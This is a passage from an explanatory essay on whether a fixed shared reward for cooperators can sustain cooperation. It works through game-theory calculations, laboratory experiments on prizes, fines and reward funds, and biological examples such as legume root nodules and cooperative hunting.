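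### Could a temporary reward establish reciprocity?

An institution might use a shared reward to get tit-for-tat players past their tipping point and then stop paying. Jiménez and colleagues found that cooperation on a grid could continue after a shared reward ended, but it was protected by clusters of neighbours rather than by reciprocity.

A temporary incentive does not always produce lasting cooperation. In *Data sharing games* (2021), simulated players had 1,000 rounds to learn to cooperate, and a regulator offered incentives only during the first 500. Without a tax that redistributed earnings, the players failed to cooperate even when the incentives were high. The study suggests that players need the tax to keep cooperating after the incentives end.

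None of these models includes a temporary shared reward for tit-for-tat players, so these calculations are inferences from their payoffs. Take b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.8, which puts the tipping point at 12.5%. Suppose that in every round the institution divides a pool of 1.2 among the cooperators in each pair. A rare tit-for-tat player among unconditional defectors then earns 0.2 in the first round with each partner and 0 afterwards, while defectors earn 0 from each other. Tit-for-tat therefore spreads, and the institution can stop paying once more than 12.5% of players use it. In a one-shot game, the same pool would support only one third cooperators, and only while the pool lasted.

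The plan can fail if some players cooperate unconditionally. Against a defector, they collect the reward in all five rounds and earn 1, while a tit-for-tat player stops cooperating after the first round and earns 0.2. If both strategies start at 1% of the population, the replicator equation predicts that tit-for-tat will never reach 2%. Unconditional cooperators rise to one third of the population, and defectors displace them when the reward ends.

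Unconditional cooperators also make it harder for reciprocity to survive by itself. *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021) describes a result from a book by Karl Sigmund about populations of reciprocators, unconditional cooperators and defectors. If the share of reciprocators starts above c/b, defectors die out, leaving reciprocators and some unconditional cooperators. With a limited number of rounds, the payoffs above give a threshold of c/(wb). When w = 0.8, at least 42% of a cooperative population must play tit-for-tat to keep defectors out, whereas tit-for-tat needs only 12.5% to spread when everyone else defects.

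The institution could avoid favouring unconditional cooperators by rewarding only the first round with each partner. Unconditional cooperators would then lose 3.8 on average to each defector, while tit-for-tat players would still gain 0.2. If the institution stopped when 15% of players used tit-for-tat, it would have paid rewards in at most about 28% of pairs at any time. However, some players might cooperate in the first round for the reward and then always defect. Tit-for-tat would do better than this strategy only if it made up more than 12.5% of the players who cooperate in the first round. This is the same tipping point as before, but measured among those players instead of the whole population.

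Players may also reciprocate less strictly. In *Adaptive dynamics of eco-evolutionary repeated games*, Mandal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) describe a player by two probabilities, those of cooperating after a partner has cooperated and after a partner has defected. They study how these probabilities change through small mutations when players also share a natural resource, and how rewards and punishments could prevent its depletion. If the resource stays constant and the game is the donation game, their equations imply that cooperation increases when the first probability exceeds the second by more than c/b.

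Suppose that players cooperate 60% of the time after cooperation and 40% after defection. With b = 3 and c = 1, this difference of 20 percentage points is too small to stop cooperation from declining. A bonus of 0.5 for each act of cooperation would halve its cost and lower the required difference to 17 points, so both probabilities would rise. Once they reached about 89% and 55%, the difference would be one third, which is the level needed without a bonus. The institution could stop paying shortly afterwards, and cooperation would keep rising. A shared pool of about 0.22 per player per round would also work, since at first only half of all moves would qualify for a share.

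If players instead began by cooperating 40% of the time whatever their partner had done, a bonus of 1.1 could still bring them to full cooperation. But they would then forgive 72% of defections. Reciprocity can sustain cooperation only if players forgive no more than two thirds of defections, so cooperation would decline again when the bonus ended.

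## Do people and other organisms respond to shared rewards as the models predict?

No published experiment seems to have tested the shared reward itself, in which people play a Prisoner's Dilemma and those who cooperate divide a fixed sum equally. Such an experiment would be simple to run. Groups of ten could play the donation game with c = 1 and a pool of 18, 45 or 72, for which the models predict about two, five and eight cooperators. The experimenter could then raise b from 3 to 30, which should not change the number of cooperators if players care only about their own earnings.

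The closest evidence comes from experiments with similar rewards, most of them in public goods games. People in these games usually start by contributing about half of what they have, even without any incentive, and then give less over the rounds. By contrast, the models predict that nobody contributes without a reward.

### Raffles

Charities often attract donors by raffling a fixed prize. If k of ten people each buy one ticket for a prize of 45, each ticket is worth 45/k on average, the same as an equal share of a pool of 45. John Morgan showed in 2000 that a raffle can raise more for a public good than a plain appeal for money, and economists have since tested this in the laboratory and the field. Real raffles differ from a shared reward in that people can buy as many tickets as they like and the ticket money usually has to cover the prize.

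Duffy and Matros (2020) study fundraisers that go ahead only if contributions are worth at least as much as the prize. They compare a lottery with an all-pay auction, in which everyone pays their bid and the highest bidder wins. The lottery can do more for the public good in some cases where the good is productive enough and people have plenty of money relative to the prize. But requiring contributions to cover the prize removes the shared reward's main attraction for the first cooperator, which is that a lone cooperator collects the whole pool. If a lone donor gives less than the prize is worth, the fundraiser does not go ahead.

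### One prize per round

The closest test of a fixed reward may be an experiment that Wu, Cressman and colleagues published in 2014. Dong, Zhang and Tao analyse its results in more detail in *The dynamics of human behavior in the public goods game with institutional incentives* (2016). In the experiment, 792 students in Beijing played 50 rounds in fixed groups of four. In each round, a player received 20 units and chose how many to contribute. The player got back 0.4 for each unit contributed, a net loss of 0.6.

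In some groups, an institution then gave a prize to one member per round, with better odds for players who had contributed more. In one version the prize was always 20. If k players contributed equally and the others gave nothing, each contributor could expect at most 20/k, so contributors competed for a fixed total much as they would for a shared pool. In other groups, the institution fined one member 20 per round, with low contributors more likely to be fined, or used both the prize and the fine.

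| Incentive of 20 per round | Average contribution (out of 20) |
|---|---|
| None | 7.55 |
| Prize | 8.95 |
| Fine | 10.79 |
| Both | 15.23 |

Contributions were not significantly higher with the prize than without it, and they declined over the 50 rounds either way. This is weak evidence against rewards because the prize was small. Four players who contribute everything give up 12 units each, so compensating them all would take 48, and the prize was 20. With that prize, the model for groups formed at random predicts that 34% of players would contribute everything, for an average contribution of 6.7 units. If each unit contributed were instead a raffle ticket for the prize, selfish players would contribute 6.25 units in equilibrium.

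Players without any incentive already gave more than that, averaging 7.55 units. If units worked like raffle tickets, giving one more at that level would have cost a player 0.6 and raised the expected prize by only about 0.5. So the result doesn't contradict the theory's prediction of how much a prize of 20 can get people to contribute. It suggests that an institution can waste a small reward on people who would have contributed anyway, which cannot happen in models where nobody cooperates without a reward.

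The experiment fits less well with the models' account of how behaviour changes. Dong and colleagues found no significant evidence that people copy those who earn more, which the replicator equation and the imitation rules assume. For each extra unit that the rest of the group had given on average, a player gave about half a unit more in the next round. Players who had just won the prize changed their next contribution by less than one unit on average, after allowing for what they and the others had given before.

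An earlier analysis of the same data found that prize winners often gave less in the next round, as if the reward had discouraged them. Dong and colleagues attribute this drop to the winners usually having given more than the rest of their group. Players who did so tended to move back toward the average whether or not they won a prize.

### A bonus and a fine of the same size

In the models, a bonus for cooperators and an equal fine for defectors have the same effect on behaviour. Bravo and Squazzoni tested a fixed bonus against a fixed fine with 144 people in groups of six whose members changed every period. A cooperator paid 10 to give the other five members 20 in total. The first ten periods had no incentives. In each of the next ten, cooperators received 5 each in some sessions, and defectors lost 5 each in others. In half of the sessions, players could also sit out a period at no cost.

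| Incentive | Cooperation if everyone had to play | Cooperation among those who chose to play | Average final earnings if everyone had to play | Average final earnings if players could sit out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 21% | 115 | 121 |
| Bonus of 5 | 32% | 49% | 148 | 172 |
| Fine of 5 | 55% | 45% | 133 | 115 |

Because 5 is only half the cost of cooperating, selfish players would defect in all six conditions. Both incentives still increased cooperation, although cooperation fell over the ten periods in every condition. When everyone had to play, the fine had a much larger effect than the bonus, which is hard to explain by differences in payoff alone. But each condition had only 24 participants, who all met one another in changing groups, so a few people could have influenced a whole session.

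The earnings include bonuses, which averaged about 16 per player over the ten periods when everyone had to play. Without the bonuses, the average player would have finished with about 132, almost the same as the 133 under fines. More people cooperated under fines, but the fines used up part of what the extra cooperation produced.

When players could sit out, the results reversed. Sasaki's model predicts that the option to leave helps fines more than it helps rewards. In the experiment, players sat out 15% of the time under fines but only 2% of the time with bonuses, and cooperation among those who stayed was slightly higher with bonuses. Bravo and Squazzoni suggest that a voluntary game with rewards led people to expect better behaviour from one another.

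### A fund that players divide among themselves

In *Endogenous rewards promote cooperation*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) had 64 participants, also students in Beijing, play the same public goods game in 16 fixed groups of four. In the rounds with rewards, a 20% tax on everyone's earnings went into a fund. Each player then had 30 points to distribute among the other three, and the fund paid out in proportion to the points received. On average, players gave 15 points to whichever of the three had contributed most, 10 to the next and 5 to the one who had contributed least.

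The fund came to 16 if nobody contributed and 25.6 if everybody contributed everything. It could grow by at most 60%, far less than the number of people with a claim on it could grow, and a larger share for one player always meant less for someone else. In these respects it resembled a fixed pool. It differed in that players provided the money, decided who got it, and often gave some to people who had contributed little.

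Half of the groups played ten rounds without rewards and then ten with them. The other half played in the opposite order.

| Rounds | No reward first | Reward first |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 10.9 | 10.0 |
| 6–10 | 7.6 | 11.5 |
| 11–15 | 14.7 (reward begins) | 9.1 (reward ends) |
| 16–20 | 14.1 | 4.0 |

The reward reversed the usual decline in contributions. Contributing also became much less costly. Each unit contributed cost 0.48 after tax, and a player who gave one unit more than the others' average got about 0.7 back in rewards. High contributors still earned slightly less than the rest of their group, but the difference was no longer statistically significant.

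Selfish players would contribute nothing in equilibrium if everyone divided their points equally, and about 7.2 if everyone divided them in proportion to contributions. Yang and colleagues prove that no way of assigning points could support contributions above 11.1 in an equilibrium where everyone contributes the same amount. The groups that started without the reward averaged 14.4, well above this limit, while those that started with it averaged 10.7.

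This fund did much better than the institution's prize, which is surprising because one version of the prize was the same size. That version rose from 16 to 25.6 with the group's contributions, which is exactly 20% of the group's earnings, but the average contribution was only 9.2. One likely reason is that the fund paid most contributors something in every round, whereas the institution paid only one of the four players. A shared pool would be more like the fund in this respect. But the two experiments also differ in other ways. The tax lowered the cost of contributing from 0.6 to 0.48, players may care more about rewards that come from one another, and the prize experiment ran for 50 rounds instead of ten.

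The groups that lost their reward are the best available evidence on what happens when an incentive ends. Their contributions fell by about one unit per round. They averaged 4.0 in the last five rounds, compared with 7.6 at the same stage of the first game for groups that had never had a reward. A well-mixed population would also stop cooperating after losing its reward. Jiménez and colleagues found that cooperation could survive on a grid, but everyone in these groups of four shared the same public good, so contributors could not form clusters away from free riders. The comparison is imperfect because the groups that lost the reward had already played ten rounds and knew that the experiment was about to end.

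### Rewards from one player to another

Rand, Dreber and colleagues (2009), in *Positive interactions promote public cooperation*, let players reward or punish each other directly. In their experiment, 192 people played a public goods game for 50 rounds in fixed groups of four. After each round, players in ten groups could pay to reduce another member's earnings, players in eleven groups could pay to increase them, and players in another eleven could do either. The remaining sixteen groups had neither option.

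Contributions declined in the groups with no incentives and stayed high in all the others. Rewards kept contributions up as well as punishment did, and left players with higher earnings because each reward was worth more to the recipient than it cost the giver. As the game went on, players used rewards more often and punishment less often. When players had both options, contributions were higher in groups that were more likely to reward good contributors, but not in groups that were more likely to punish free riders.

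These rewards worked very differently from a shared pool. Each player could reward all three of the others, so a contributor lost nothing when someone else also contributed. Players also kept the same identities from round to round, so two people could keep rewarding each other, a form of direct reciprocity. Rand and colleagues note that earlier experiments had found rewards largely ineffective when players could not tell who had rewarded them. The result is therefore better evidence for reciprocity than for rewards from a central fund.

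### What the experiments show together

In *Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation* (2011), Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange combined 187 results from 76 papers on social dilemmas. Only 33 of the results were about rewards, and the other 154 were about punishment. They measured each effect as the difference between average cooperation with and without the incentive, divided by the standard deviation. An effect of 0.5 means that the average person with a reward cooperates more than about 69% of people without one.

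| Experiments | Effect of rewards | Effect of punishment |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Played once | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Repeated | 0.81 | 0.87 |

Rewards and punishment did not differ significantly in any of the three rows. Repetition made a much larger difference. When people played only once, the 95% confidence interval for rewards ran from −0.03 to 0.35, so rewards may have had no effect. This seems to conflict with the theory, which predicts that a reward that covers the cost of cooperating will work even between strangers who never meet again. However, Balliet and colleagues did not separate such rewards from smaller ones, many of which the models predict will fail.

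Some of their other comparisons are difficult to interpret. Rewards seemed to work better when a participant had to pay to provide them (0.97) than when they were free (0.32), which could suggest that rewards from an outside pool would work less well. But every experiment with costly rewards was a repeated game, while many of the free rewards came from one-shot games. Cost still mattered in an analysis that controlled for the number of rounds, but that analysis combined rewards with punishment. Similarly, rewards had a larger effect in the United States (0.88) than in the Netherlands (0.16), but all the Dutch experiments were one-shot.

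The true effect of rewards also varies widely around the average, with a standard deviation of 0.45 across settings. If the effects follow a bell curve, rewards would reduce cooperation in about one setting in eight. The estimate for the Prisoner's Dilemma, 0.11, comes from a single experiment and is too imprecise to be useful.

### Do people avoid the crowd?

None of these experiments tests whether people stop cooperating once there are too many others to share with, but market-entry games test a similar choice. Each player either stays out of a market and receives a fixed amount, or enters and receives less the more players enter. If the market has room for five, entering pays more than staying out when fewer than five players enter in total, and less when more than five do.

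A shared reward has the same structure. In the ten-player donation game with a pool of 45 and c = 1, a player gains 36 by cooperating if nobody else does, 2.25 if three others do, and nothing if four do, but loses 1.5 if five do. The pool therefore has room for five cooperators, as the market has room for five firms.

In experiments that Daniel Kahneman described in 1988, the number of people who entered such a market was close to its capacity, even though they could not talk to one another. Kahneman wrote that to a psychologist, this looked like magic. In 1995, James Sundali, Amnon Rapoport and Darryl Seale reported similar results for groups of 20 with many different capacities. In such experiments, slightly too many people tend to enter small markets and slightly too few enter large ones, but the average number of entrants closely follows the capacity.

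Individual players are less predictable. In the mixed equilibrium, everyone would enter with the same probability, but some people enter almost every time and others hardly ever do. John Duffy and Ed Hopkins found in 2005 that groups could sort themselves over 100 rounds into players who regularly entered and players who regularly stayed out, particularly if players could see what each of the others did. A group with a shared reward would need the same kind of sorting to settle at exactly five cooperators, but a large population with changing groups would need only the right average rate of cooperation.

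These results support the idea that people can respond to a crowded reward. But an entrant does nothing for the players who stay out, whereas a cooperator gives each of the others a benefit b. Selfish players would ignore this benefit when choosing, but real players may not. Some might cooperate to help even when their share of the reward no longer covers the cost. Others might resent the defectors, who earn 15 each in the example with b = 3 and a pool of 45, while the cooperators earn 12.

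Dong and colleagues found that people also tend to follow the group in public goods games, while in market-entry games they have to avoid the crowd. A shared reward would pull them in both directions. If the tendency to follow is stronger, a group might drift toward everyone cooperating or everyone defecting instead of settling in between. The incentive to avoid the crowd is also weak near the equilibrium, since the sixth cooperator loses only 1.5. An experiment could measure which tendency is stronger by comparing a shared reward with a market-entry game that has the same gains from joining.

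### Plants and the microbes in their roots

Cuesta and colleagues suggest that shared rewards might exist in nature, for example where a host gives more resources to the symbionts that help it. The best-studied hosts are legumes such as soybeans. Bacteria called rhizobia live in nodules on the plants' roots and turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use. This takes energy that the bacteria could otherwise use to grow and reproduce. A plant usually has many nodules with different strains, so a strain that provides no nitrogen could live off the sugar the plant makes using nitrogen from other strains.

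In 2003, Toby Kiers and colleagues tested what happens to such free riders. They replaced the nitrogen around the roots with argon, so that a normally helpful strain could fix almost no nitrogen. They did this to whole plants, to half of a root system, and to single nodules. In each case, the bacteria that could not fix nitrogen produced about half as many offspring as those that could. Both groups were the same strain, so the difference must have come from the plant's response or the lack of nitrogen, not from the bacteria's genes. The plants seemed to reduce the oxygen supply to the unproductive nodules.

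This favors cooperation, but it does not show that nodules divide a fixed total. The plant's response to a single nodule looks more like a separate reward or penalty for each partner. If the reward were shared, a productive nodule would get less when the plant had more productive nodules, but the experiment did not vary their number. The bacteria that fixed no nitrogen also did much better than defectors do under a shared reward, where defectors receive nothing from the pool.

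A plant can make only so much sugar in a day, so its nodules must compete for it to some extent. Over a longer period, however, the nitrogen they supply helps the plant grow and make more sugar. The total reward then increases with the bacteria's cooperation, as it does when a tax on earnings funds it.

Competition between partners is clearer in peas. Annet Westhoek and colleagues reported in 2021 on plants that carried two of three nearly identical bacterial strains, one that fixed a lot of nitrogen, one that fixed less and one that fixed none. Nodules with the intermediate strain grew large when the other strain fixed nothing, but were small and received less carbon when the other strain was the best one. A partner's reward therefore depends on which other partners are present, as it does under a shared reward. But the plant favours the best strains rather than dividing its carbon equally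 among all that help, so a moderately helpful strain can lose most of its reward to a single better competitor.

Many plants also exchange carbon, in the form of sugar, for phosphorus from fungi in their roots. Kiers and colleagues found in 2011 that plants gave more carbon to fungi that supplied more phosphorus, and that fungi supplied more phosphorus to roots that gave them more carbon. Both sides can have several partners and adjust what they give to each, so the exchange is closer to trade or direct reciprocity than to a central pool.

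### Sharing a kill

Cuesta and colleagues also suggest the example of animals that hunt together, which do divide a limited amount of food. When a group kills a monkey or a zebra, each animal that eats leaves less for the others. Whether dividing the food rewards cooperation depends on which animals get to eat.

Christophe Boesch found that chimpanzees in the Taï Forest in Ivory Coast who took part in a hunt generally got more meat than those who only watched or arrived later, though bystanders often got some. He found no comparable advantage for hunters at Gombe in Tanzania. A lion pride's kill is even less like a reward shared among cooperators and closer to a public good, because members usually eat from it whether or not they helped. David Scheel and Craig Packer found in 1991 that lions often held back when others were hunting easy prey.

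Even if only the hunters eat, there is another difference. An institution pays out its pool however little a lone cooperator achieves, but a lone hunter eats only if the hunt succeeds. Suppose that a kill is worth 12, each hunter spends 2 on the hunt, and one, two, three, four or five hunters succeed 10%, 40%, 60%, 70% or 75% of the time. The expected share per hunter is then:

| Hunters | Expected share of a kill | Share if someone simply provided 12 |
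|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 12 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 6 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 4 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 3 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 2.4 |

A lone hunter would lose 0.8 and so would have no reason to start. Two who set out together would each gain 0.4, and others could profitably join until there were four. With a guaranteed 12 to share, the first hunter would gain 10, and a fifth would still gain.
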